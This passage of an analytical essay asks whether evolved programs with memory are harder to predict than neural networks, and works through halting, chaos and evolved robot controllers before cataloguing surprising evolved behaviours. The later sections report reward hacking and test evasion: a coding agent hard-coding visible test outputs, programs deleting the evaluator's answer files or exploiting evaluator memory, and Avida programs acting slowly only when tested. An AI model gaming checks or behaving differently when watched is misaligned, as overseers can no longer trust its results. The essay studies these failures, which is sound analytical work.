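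Dos Santos and colleagues built a system around Google's Gemini model that found and proved exact rules of this sort for eleven more undecided machines. No one yet knows whether any of the eleven stops. Exact rules make a run much faster to simulate, but they don't necessarily show whether it ever stops. John Conway proved in 1972 that, for a general class of Collatz-like rules, no algorithm can decide whether a sequence ever reaches 1.

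The standard axioms of mathematics, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, cannot settle whether some machines ever stop. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in these axioms. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the axioms cannot prove this. So although Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about any particular program, a given set of axioms cannot supply one for every program.

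These machines are extreme cases, however. People found them by searching enormous numbers of machines for the ones that run longest or resist analysis, whereas an evolutionary search usually rewards something else. Only about one in 14 million of the five-state machines that Blanchard and colleagues checked needed its own proof. The busy beaver results show that a tiny looping program can be very hard to predict, but they don't show that this is typical.

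### What finite memory changes

One might object that the halting problem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. *Turing kicked us out of Heaven* (2023), an issue of the programmers' newsletter Computer Things, describes a keynote speaker who said that a programming language had solved the halting problem because all its programs had a timeout.

The objection is mathematically sound. A deterministic program that receives no further input and has b bits of state, counting both its variables and its position in the code, has 2ᵇ possible configurations. After 2ᵇ steps, it has either stopped or repeated a configuration, and if it has repeated one, it will cycle forever. Running it for 2ᵇ steps therefore shows whether it ever stops.

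At a billion steps per second, this takes about a second for 30 bits, 18 minutes for 40 bits and 13 days for 50 bits. For 100 bits, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years. Three 32-bit variables already hold 96 bits. The program may stop or repeat much sooner, but we can't assume in advance that it will.

Computer Things replies that limiting a program changes the question it answers. Its example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. With unlimited memory, the program stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. (Blanchard and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only 25 states that does the same.) If the program also stops at a set maximum, it is certain to finish, but it tests the conjecture only up to that number.

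This reply is good for mathematicians but weaker for someone who has to rely on an evolved controller. That person will run the finite program and has little practical interest in what it would do with unlimited memory. The obstacle for them is the amount of computation the analysis needs, and complexity theory describes how that amount grows with the size of the program.

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however many steps it takes. Each class contains the one before, and most computer scientists believe that each is strictly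 larger than the one before. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

| Kind of program | Does this input lead to a forbidden output? | Does any input lead to a forbidden output? |
|---|---|---|
| No loops | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Loops, b bits of memory | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Loops, unlimited memory | Undecidable | Undecidable |

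The size of the problem is the length of the program plus, where it applies, the number of bits b. A feedforward network with limited-precision numbers counts as a loop-free program, unless it is applied repeatedly to its own output. Running a loop-free program once on a bad input is enough to prove that it can go wrong. If the program has loops, that run may take up to 2ᵇ steps, so naming the bad input is not enough.

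Loops therefore make the largest difference to questions about a single input. Questions about all inputs are already hard to answer for loop-free programs. A feedforward network with 100 input bits has 2^100 possible inputs, and a program with 100 bits of state has the same number of configurations, so trying every case is impractical for both. Like Rice's theorem, these classifications describe the worst case for a whole class of programs. The counter with 60 states, for example, is easy to analyse completely, while a large network may not be.

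A controller that receives a new sensor reading at every step can return to an earlier configuration and then behave differently, so one repeated configuration doesn't show that it will keep repeating the same cycle. The analysis has to cover every configuration that some sequence of readings can produce. There are still at most 2ᵇ of these, so the question remains decidable.

### Betting that a long run will never end

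Calude and Stay proved that a random program that has run for long enough will probably never stop. For any whole number k, one can compute a time T such that a random N-bit program still running at time T has less than a 2⁻ᵏ chance of ever stopping. For k = 20, that chance is less than one in a million.

The theorem assumes that all programs of N bits are equally likely, and that stopping times follow a probability distribution that a computer can calculate. Because the probabilities of all stopping times add up to one, there is a time T beyond which the probabilities of all later times add up to less than 2⁻ᵏ.

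How long to run a program before giving up on it therefore depends heavily on the choice of distribution. If the probability of time t is 1/(t(t + 1)), the times from T onwards have a total probability of 1/T, so reducing the risk to one in a million takes a million steps. If the probability is 2⁻ᵗ, the times after T have a total probability of 2⁻ᵀ, and 20 steps are enough, though that is too short a wait for a real program. Calude and Stay argue that the choice matters little in the limit, since every computable distribution makes very long times rare, but it still affects the number of steps needed in practice.

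Calude and Stay also argue that the times at which a program of N bits could stop become a vanishing share of all times beyond a threshold of about 2²ᴺ steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on the machine. If such a program stops at time t, then "run this program and count its steps" is a description of t that is barely longer than the program. Most large numbers have no description that short, just as most long strings of random digits cannot be compressed.

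A program can still stop after the threshold. Dos Santos and colleagues put the number of six-state machines at about 2.32 × 10¹⁷, so a 58-bit number can identify any one of them. The threshold for 58 bits is around 2¹¹⁷ steps, again up to a constant. The record holder runs immensely longer than that before it stops, so anyone who gave up at the threshold would wrongly conclude that it never stops.

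The threshold is also too large to reach in practice. For a 100-bit program it is at least 2²⁰¹ steps, or about 3 × 10⁶⁰, and Calude and Stay call such runs hopeless. They also warn that the result depends on the machine. For any given program, one can build a universal machine on which that program is only one bit long, which makes its threshold artificially small.

Like the T7 study, the theorem describes random programs, so it doesn't give the probability that an evolved program will stop. A step limit removes the need to estimate that probability.

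### Sensitivity to small errors

Even when a loop will clearly keep running, its later values may be impossible to predict in practice. For example, suppose a loop repeats x := 4x(1 − x), starting from some x between 0 and 1. We can write x as sin²θ for some angle θ. One pass then gives 4 sin²θ(1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each pass doubles the angle and any error in it. After 33 passes, the error has grown by a factor of 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ in the angle has then become 0.86 radians, which is too large for a useful prediction of x, since x only ranges from 0 to 1.

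In one sense this loop is completely predictable, because the value after n passes is sin²(2ⁿθ), which can be computed without running each pass. But each pass loses one binary digit of precision, so predicting the value after 1,000 passes requires knowing the starting value to about 300 decimal digits. The loop contains no randomness, so exactly the same starting number and arithmetic always give the same results. Its sensitivity to small differences matters when the starting value comes from a sensor, or when two computers round their results differently.

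Many loops are not this sensitive to small errors. Each pass multiplies a small error by the slope of the update rule at the current value, so the error shrinks if the slopes are mostly between −1 and 1. Changing the 4 in the rule to a 2 removes the sensitivity. With x := 2x(1 − x), the starting values 0.3 and 0.31 become 0.4997 and 0.4998 after three passes, and every starting value strictly between 0 and 1 leads to 0.5. A mutation of one constant can therefore make a loop sensitive or remove its sensitivity. In the counter, a count that is off by one stays off by one.

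A feedforward network can be just as sensitive to its input. For x between 0 and 1, two ReLU units can compute 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0. Its slope is 2 before the peak and −2 after it, so it doubles the distance between two values on the same side of ½. A network that stacks 33 such layers has only 66 ReLU units, no loop and no memory, but it can turn an error of 10⁻¹⁰ into one of about 0.86. A trained image classifier may also change its label when the pixels change too slightly for a person to notice.

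A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, so anyone can calculate from its weights, without running it, a limit on how much an error can grow. For the 33-layer network, the limit is a factor of 2³³. If the same two units sit inside a loop, the limit after n passes is 2ⁿ, which keeps rising for as long as the loop runs.

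## Whether readable code makes an evolved program easier to predict

Working out how fast an error grows in x := 4x(1 − x) takes a little algebra and no runs, but only because the rule is there to read. Anyone who has the code of an evolved program can try the same thing. This suggests an argument that evolved programs are easier to predict than networks:

1. Every instruction in an evolved program has an exact, known meaning.
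2. A person can therefore read the program, step through it and delete the parts that do nothing.
3. Someone who has done so can say what the program will do in situations that nobody has tried.
4. Nobody can do this with the weights of a network.
5. Therefore an evolved program is easier to predict than a network, even if the program has memory.

The first premise is also true of networks. A network multiplies, adds and compares numbers with zero, and anyone can work through max(0, 2x + 1) on paper. A network with a million weights is hard to follow because it has so many of these steps, and none of them has a purpose that people recognise. So the argument holds only if evolved programs are short or divide into parts that a reader can understand. Even then, the reader may not be able to predict what the program will do, as with the four-line Collatz loop.

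Google DeepMind used this kind of argument when it chose its evolved data-centre scheduling rule over a network trained by trial and error (deep reinforcement learning). The rule is a short formula that scores a machine by comparing the processing power and memory a job needs with what the machine has free. It stores nothing between calls and has no loop, so this case doesn't test whether readable code makes up for the difficulties that a program's own memory brings.

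### A robot that loses the use of a leg

*Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023) compares evolved programs that have memory with networks on the same tasks. The programs, evolved by a system called AutoRobotics-Zero, store their values in registers. One function fills the registers with evolved constants at the start of a run. Another reads the sensors and sets the motors at every time step, and the registers keep their contents between steps. A program can also have up to six extra functions with their own lasting memory, each of which runs only if one number is smaller than another. These functions can't call each other, which rules out endless recursion. The programs therefore have state and recurrence, but each time step takes a limited number of operations.

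In the first task, a simulated four-legged robot must walk forward at one metre per second for up to ten seconds. At a random moment, all the motors in one randomly chosen leg stop working and the leg swings loose. No sensor reports the failure. The program receives 37 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and sets 12 joint angles. The robot earns up to one point per time step, for at most 1,000 steps, and loses points for walking at the wrong speed or changing its commands abruptly. The run ends if the robot falls.

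Kelly and colleagues compared the evolved programs with a stateless feedforward network and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a common type of recurrent network. The best evolved program scored 570, while neither network scored above 360 within the million-trial limit. In further tests with 100 runs for each leg, only the evolved program could stay upright whichever leg failed, although it had trouble moving forward after losing the front left leg. The feedforward network coped only with the loss of the back right leg. The LSTM fell after every kind of failure, so memory alone was not enough to keep it upright.

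The evolved programs were also much smaller, both here and on a second task, which involved balancing a pole on a cart:

| | Evolved program | Feedforward network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory between steps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot: adjustable numbers | 608 | Over 2,500 | Over 9,200 |
| Robot: operations per step | At most 2,080 | Over 5,100 | Over 18,400 |
| Pole: adjustable numbers | 11 | Over 1,100 | Over 4,600 |
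| Pole: operations per step | 25 | Over 2,300 | Over 9,200 |

The robot program has fewer than 40 lines, and Kelly and colleagues worked out part of how it operates. It combines the 37 sensor readings into a single number and compares this with two thresholds, which gives four outcomes. The readings affect the motors only through these outcomes. The thresholds rise and fall in a steady rhythm, even after a leg fails, much like the activity of nerve circuits that control rhythmic movement in animals. The sequence of outcomes changes when a leg fails, and they conjecture that this change triggers the new way of walking. They left a full analysis to future work.

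The program reduces 37 readings to one of four outcomes, a large simplification that would be hard to find by looking at 9,000 weights. But its next action also depends on what it has stored, and over ten time steps there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of outcomes. Kelly and colleagues found the steady rhythm and the changed sequence by plotting runs. Even a complete account of the program would not be enough to predict whether the robot will fall, because that also depends on the robot's body and the ground.

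Another network design or training method might have done better than the networks in this comparison. Kelly and colleagues reported results only for networks with layers of 32 units, trained with an optimiser called Augmented Random Search. They also tried a second optimiser, which scored only about 100 on the robot tasks, but left out its results. The robot program came from the best of 20 evolutionary runs. Nobody formally verified it, so the evidence that it stays upright comes only from simulated runs.

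### A controller with eleven numbers

In the second task, a cart has to move left and right to keep a pole balanced for 1,000 time steps. During the run, the track may tilt, and the motor's strength and the friction in the joint may change. When the changes were sudden, the evolved programs scored close to the maximum of 1,000 and clearly beat the LSTMs. When the changes were gradual, the best LSTM did at least as well as the evolved programs on every version of the task and better on the tilting track.

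Kelly and colleagues also tested programs whose memory they erased at every step. These failed when everything changed gradually, but evolution found some that succeeded when the changes were sudden. The feedforward network failed in both cases.

One of the programs evolved for gradual changes has only four lines:

```
s0 = a*s2 + action
s1 = s0 + s1 + b*action + V·obs
s2 = s0 + c*s1
action = s0 + W·obs
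```

`obs` holds the four sensor readings, and `V·obs` and `W·obs` are weighted sums of them. The first two lines use the action from the previous step. Kelly and colleagues point out that the program is a recurrent network with three stored numbers. It is also a generalised form of the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

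Algebra can predict a good deal about this program. Each step multiplies the three stored numbers by a fixed matrix and adds terms for the sensor readings and the last action. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which old contents shrink or grow at each step. With the published values a = −0.549 and c = 0.082, the two nonzero eigenvalues solve λ² − 0.406λ − 0.549 = 0, so they are about 0.971 and −0.565. The longest-lasting part of the memory therefore fades by half about every 24 steps. Kelly and colleagues give the eigenvalues as 0, 1 and −0.594, which would mean that part of the memory never fades. Those numbers are the matrix's diagonal entries, which would be its eigenvalues if the matrix were triangular, but it isn't.

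The last action itself depends on the stored numbers. Including this feedback changes the factors to about 0, 0.43 and 0.974. They are all below 1, so the stored numbers can't grow without limit as long as the sensor readings stay within limits. This is true of every run, however long, so memory doesn't have to make a program unpredictable. (Whether the pole stays up is a separate question that also depends on the physics of the cart.)

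However, the algebra would be the same if these eleven numbers came in a file of network weights. The controller is predictable because it is small and linear, and writing it as code makes little difference. Kelly and colleagues' search favours small programs, since it starts with simple ones and is twice as likely to delete an instruction as to insert one. The networks, by contrast, had a fixed size.

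### When people or the search simplify the code

Later work has produced controllers in ordinary Python. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, evolved programs without memory. Their best program for swinging a pendulum upright chooses between two rules. Near the top, it applies a torque that depends on the angle and speed. Elsewhere, it applies full torque in the direction the pendulum is already moving. A reader can predict that the pendulum will swing higher and higher until it gets near the top.

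Even here, the translation from code into mathematics seems to have dropped a minus sign. In Bosio and Mueller's equation of motion, a torque with the same sign as the tilt pushes the pendulum over, and their formula for the program produces such a torque when the pendulum is nearly upright. The code avoids this by reversing the sign of one input, but the formula leaves out that reversal.

A second program, which moves a cup to catch a ball on a string, is harder to follow. Some of its branches check whether the cup is beyond 0.8, which never happens because the cup can only move between −0.25 and 0.25. Bosio and Mueller removed these branches and regrouped the rest into two short rules. From watching the program run, they also noticed that the ball kept hitting the side of the cup, so they added two lines that lower the cup slightly when the ball is above it. The program then missed the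 ball much less often in 10,000 simulated attempts. Readable code helped them fix the fault, but they didn't predict it from the code.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve to evolve Python programs that do have memory. The programs predict a player's next move in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors, with data from 411 people and four language models. The best programs predicted the people and one of the language models about as well as a recurrent network did, and predicted the other three language models better than the network did.

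The fitness function in this study rewarded simplicity as well as accuracy. It measured simplicity by Halstead effort, which estimates how hard a program is to understand from the number and variety of its operations and variables. Even with this reward, Wang and colleagues analysed the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best for each kind of player, rather than the most accurate one.

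The stored values in these simpler programs have a clear meaning. The program for human players counts how often the opponent has chosen each move. The programs for Google's Gemini models keep separate counts for each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses an even larger table. A reader can follow this kind of memory much more easily than the thresholds in the robot program. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, not as proven mechanisms.

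### Inactive code and growth

Without a reward for simplicity, evolved programs can become very large. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) evolved programs for a six-bit problem in which two bits select one of the other four as the output. The programs could use AND, OR, NAND and NOR, and each was tested on all 64 combinations of input bits. Some searches ran for up to 100,000 generations, and some programs grew to more than 100 million operations and inputs. Langdon stopped one shorter run when a program reached a million operations and inputs, but on average only 497 of these affected the output.

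Inactive code can arise when part of a program always evaluates to 0. For example, x AND (x NAND x) is always 0, because x NAND x is the opposite of x. If a program combines this expression with a huge expression T using AND, the result is 0 whatever T contains, so recombination that changes T has no effect.

Recombination is less likely to break a large program than a small one if most of the large program is inactive, because the change usually falls in a part that doesn't matter. Selection removes the broken offspring, which tend to come from smaller parents, so the average program size goes up. Langdon's programs have no loops or memory, so the growth doesn't depend on either.

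Memory can make inactive code harder to identify. Langdon's 64 tests covered every possible input, so any code that never affected the output during them was certain to be inactive. In a program with state, a branch that no test reaches may still run after a longer series of inputs. When computation is unbounded, no general method can find all the inactive code, because deciding whether a program ever reaches a given line is as hard as the halting problem.

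Programs seem to grow less in searches that use language models. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied 121 such searches of 100 steps each. On mathematical tasks, the median best program was 33% longer than the starting program, and on programming contests it stayed about the same length. However, the number of numerical constants in programs for the mathematical tasks rose by 70%, and tuning constants was the most common kind of edit overall. A reader can see the value of such a constant but often can't see the reason for it. About 30% of the lines the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

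### Code that people don't read

Code can also become more complicated during a search without becoming very long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search tried about 2,500 designs. An early one gives each part of a text several scores, takes the highest value of each score and adds these up with learned weights. The final one also uses the lowest values, passes the scores through learned gates that strengthen or weaken them, and adds two penalties during training. The extra parts reduced the weighted test error only from 2.87% to 2.53%, and one of the team's own designs reached 2.50%.

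Late in the search, the best programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues think this was probably because one of their prompts asked for crazy ideas. The probes are network designs, not programs with memory, but any code that a language model writes may contain misleading comments, and a reader who trusts them may predict the wrong behaviour.

People may not read long programs. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. A single experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The mathematicians mostly judged the programs by their scores, the mathematical objects they produced, pictures of those objects and short AI-written summaries. One mathematician couldn't tell whether a result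 was "just a lucky configuration" or a new strategy. Another often found that a program that seemed to do well was exploiting the scoring.

Some of these mathematicians rarely write code, so experienced programmers might have read more of the evolved code. Mathematicians also have less need to understand a program than a robot's operator does. In most of the work by Georgiev and colleagues, the program is a search procedure, and what matters is the mathematical object it finds, which people can check directly. A robot's operator can't check the controller's future actions that way.

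### What people can read in networks

The weights of the biggest networks are still largely unreadable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards problems of more direct practical use. Anthropic's team, which used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from the text alone.

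Partial methods are improving, however. Anthropic already uses monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better tool for showing which concepts a language model represents in its middle layers. It sorts the activity in each layer into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Such a tool can show what a network is working on at the moment, but the algebra for the cart-pole controller covers every future run.

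But that controller has 11 adjustable numbers, and these tools are for networks with billions of them. Small networks can be easy to read too, and researchers can sometimes extract a small state machine from a recurrent one. A fairer test would have people predict what an evolved program with memory and a network of similar size and ability will each do in new situations. Bosio and Mueller suggested user studies of their programs but did not run any, and Kelly and colleagues based their claim that evolved controllers are interpretable on their own analysis.

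## Unexpected behaviours and how far memory or loops explain them

Nobody seems to have run such a prediction test, but many evolved systems have done things their designers did not predict. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 cases, told by the researchers involved. These cases are evidence that evolved programs are harder to predict than feedforward networks only if memory or loops caused the surprises.

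We can check each case by asking whether a stateless, loop-free system with the same inputs, outputs and evaluator could have earned the same score in the same way. If so, the surprise is not evidence about memory or loops. A program with no state of its own can also exploit memory outside itself, such as a file on disk that carries information from one run to the next.

The causes fall into four groups: the program's internal state, its running time, its side effects on the evaluator, and a flawed fitness function. Every case of reward hacking involves a flawed fitness function in some sense, because unwanted behaviour scored well. This section therefore counts it as the cause only when the hack did not depend on any of the other three.

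### Flawed fitness functions

GenProg repairs faulty programs by genetic programming, and its fitness function counts the tests a candidate passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

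This program has no state and no loops. Sorting lists of every length takes a loop, so a ban on loops would have ruled out any real solution while still allowing this hack. The missing requirement was that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg eventually produced working repairs after researchers changed the fitness function or prohibited certain behaviours.

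In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on the deck of a carrier. A cable catches the plane, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Its force calculation could overflow, meaning that a number too large for its storage space rolls over to zero, as a 16-bit counter does at 65,536. An enormous force on the plane could therefore register as zero, which the fitness function scored as a perfectly gentle landing. A controller could trigger the same overflow without memory or loops by ignoring its sensors and always applying a huge pressure, and a feedforward network can easily produce a constant output.

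Some of the surprising results weren't programs, so memory and loops can't explain them. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. A search for better optical systems produced a design with one lens more than 20 metres thick. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law.

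Feedforward networks can exploit bugs too. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert. Players of this kind are typically convolutional networks, a feedforward design for processing images. The player finished the first level in an unusual sequence that stopped the game from moving to the second. The platforms started to blink, and the player collected points until time ran out. It scored nearly a million, against a previous record of around 24,000. The game's original developers hadn't known about the bug, although they had worked on a different version.

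More recently, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code by themselves, on 30 large programming tasks. A search procedure around each agent selected which versions to develop further, using tests that the agent could see, while a second set of tests stayed hidden. For one task, a compiler for the C language, an agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search had already produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it selected the table for its higher visible score.

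A lookup table needs no memory between inputs, and for inputs of limited size it needs no loop. If anything, restricting a search to loop-free programs makes it more likely to produce programs that memorise the tests, since such programs may have to list their inputs anyway.

### Side effects on the evaluator

In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which it read from text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although anyone who read them could see they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare against, the fitness function gave every program a perfect score.

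Deleting a file takes a single instruction, so the program needed permission to delete files but no variables or loops. The lasting effect was in the file system, which all the candidates shared. A feedforward network normally can't delete files because it only outputs numbers, but it could if someone connected its outputs to a tool that runs commands.

Sometimes a program's numerical outputs are enough to produce unexpected behaviour, without memory or loops. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that received the board as input and returned the coordinates of its move. Its output units used an exponential function, so it could choose squares extremely far away. Networks that did this at the start of a game often won, because their opponents ran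 out of memory when enlarging their stored boards to include the distant square. The opponents then crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

Given an input of 14, an exponential unit outputs e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and a board with sides of that length has about 1.4 trillion squares. Any feedforward network with such an output unit can produce this move. The memory problem was in the opponents' programs, and a rule requiring moves to be close to existing pieces would have prevented it.

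Sakana AI had a similar problem with kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics card. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose kernels and an evolutionary search keeps the fast ones that give correct results. The paper reported that the kernels matched or beat the standard code on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. But an outside user on Twitter, @main_horse, tested the kernels and helped the team discover that some had avoided the correctness check through a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory.

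Lange and colleagues say this happened in a small percentage of cases, and that they have made the evaluation code more robust. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a company statement, made after outsiders had failed to confirm the speed-ups, that mentions only "a number of cases".

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how a hack of this general type works on KernelBench, the set of 250 tasks that Sakana used. The evaluator runs a trusted reference program, which leaves the correct answer in a block of memory. It then runs the candidate and reads the candidate's answer from the same block. A candidate that does nothing passes because the correct answer is still there, and it runs very fast. The hack relies on state in the evaluator, since the candidate is an empty program. Overwriting the block before each candidate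 runs would prevent this.

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve encountered hacks that depended on what a program can return. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function, but that function still has to handle whatever the candidate program returns. One mathematician told Bäuerle and colleagues that the system had invented a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. If an evaluator counts the points in an arrangement by checking the list's length, such a list can return any number, however few points it holds. Other candidates returned an unexpected type of value that the scoring code happened to score highly.

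Neither hack needs loops or stored values. They work because Python lets a program define what happens when other code inspects its output, whereas a network's output is usually a plain array of numbers. This difference comes from how programs and networks are represented, and it would apply equally to a stateless program. Copying the candidate's output into ordinary numbers before scoring it would remove the difference.

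### Running time

One GenProg project limited the processor time each candidate program could use, to stop candidates from running forever. The search then produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program performs no computation.

A feedforward network could not have done this because it has no instruction for waiting, so this case supports the claim that programs have extra ways to go wrong. However, the program needed only one call to a sleep function, not a loop. A step limit wouldn't have caught it, because a sleeping program executes no instructions. Limiting wall-clock time or leaving the sleep function out of the language would solve the problem.

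Loops caused one of the surprises in Avida, a simulated computer in which small programs copy themselves and compete. Each program copies its own instructions one by one in a loop, until an "if" instruction detects that the program has copied the last one. Reviewers of a paper on one set of experiments noticed that the populations fell into two groups. The researchers found that the programs in one group had about 50 instructions, like their ancestor, and those in the other had about twice as many.

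A mutation had added a second copy instruction to the loop, so the loop checked for the end of the program only after every two copies. In a program with 51 instructions, the checks come after the 50th and 52nd copies, so the loop misses the end and starts copying again from the beginning. It reaches the last instruction for the second time on the 102nd copy, and since 102 is even, the check finally works. The offspring is twice as long as its parent, though nobody had rewarded the programs for doubling their length. The small edit had this large effect because it was inside a loop. If the program had instead used 51 separate copy instructions, one more would have added a single instruction to the offspring.

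### Internal state

Memory played a clearer part in an experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, who were studying how neural networks can learn a new task without forgetting an old one. They evolved networks whose connections could change during a lifetime. They showed each network various objects several times and rewarded or punished it for eating them. They changed which objects were poisonous in every generation, so that new networks would have to learn which ones to avoid.

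Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of the information about the objects. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so the networks could eat only the food by reversing their latest reward, which made them eat every second item. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

This hack requires information about the previous item. A stateless network whose only input is the current mushroom has no information about whether mushrooms are poisonous in this generation, so it would be right only about half the time. One bit about the previous item is enough, and it could come from outside the network. If the simulator supplied the latest reward as an input, a feedforward network could use the same hack. The task the researchers intended requires more memory than the hack, because the network has to store whether each kind of object is safe.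 Banning memory would therefore have prevented the intended solution as well as the hack.

The behaviour of programs in an Avida experiment by Charles Ofria looks more like deliberate concealment. Ofria wanted to study how programs become robust to mutations without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused to measure the new program's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked slow in the test and survived.

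Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment, but speeds continued to rise. Programs in Avida gain speed by performing certain tasks, and they now performed these tasks only some of the time. If a program performs a task with probability p each time, it looks slow in the test with probability 1 − p and benefits afterwards with probability p. The chance of both is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

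This case doesn't need memory, although it probably seems to more than any of the others. To recognise a fixed test input, a program only has to compare its present input with a constant, which a feedforward network can do too. A program can also act at random without stored values if its inputs are random, for example by performing a task only when it receives an even number. With memory, a program could have counted inputs and changed its behaviour once the test was over, but Ofria's programs didn't need such tricks to pass.

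A different Avida experiment produced a program that did count. Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded programs for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. No sensor could detect the end of the trail, so the researchers thought the best possible program would take one step too many. In one run, a program earned a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end. A stateless program can't do this, because it can respond only to its current sensor readings. Lehman and colleagues class the program as a legitimate solution. But it stopped after a fixed number of steps, so it would presumably fail on a longer trail. Someone who only watched it follow the original trail might not realise this.

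The most famous case is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. It had no clock, the regular signal that makes all the stored values in an ordinary digital circuit change in step. Signals could therefore travel around its feedback loops as fast as the components allowed.

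The circuit needed some form of memory because a square wave is either high or low at any instant, whatever its frequency. To tell frequencies apart, the circuit had to retain some trace of how long the signal had stayed at one level. The surprise was that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on quirks of that particular chip. Thompson also expected no change when he disabled the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, but performance got worse, apparently because some subtle electromagnetic coupling linked them to it.

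Unclocked feedback probably contributed to this. The speed of a signal through a component changes slightly with temperature and from chip to chip. In a clocked circuit, the clock period is long enough for these differences not to matter, but an unclocked circuit's behaviour can depend on them. A stateless analogue circuit can also drift with temperature, though, for example if it compares a voltage with a threshold. In a simulator with ideal components, Thompson's circuit would have had no stray coupling to exploit. His fitness tests used one chip in one room, and testing each candidate on several chips at several temperatures would have favoured more robust designs.

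### How common these behaviours are

These stories are hand-picked. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. Researchers are more likely to remember and send in an entertaining failure than a dull one, and nobody knows how many searches went exactly as planned. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments but don't report how many of the 2,300 experiments it affected.

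The objection is correct that we can't use the collection to estimate what share of surprises memory causes. Only a few of the cases above depend on memory, but a different selection might have given a different impression. Still, a single program that returns an empty list is enough to show that reward hacking doesn't require memory or loops, even if many other cases went unreported.

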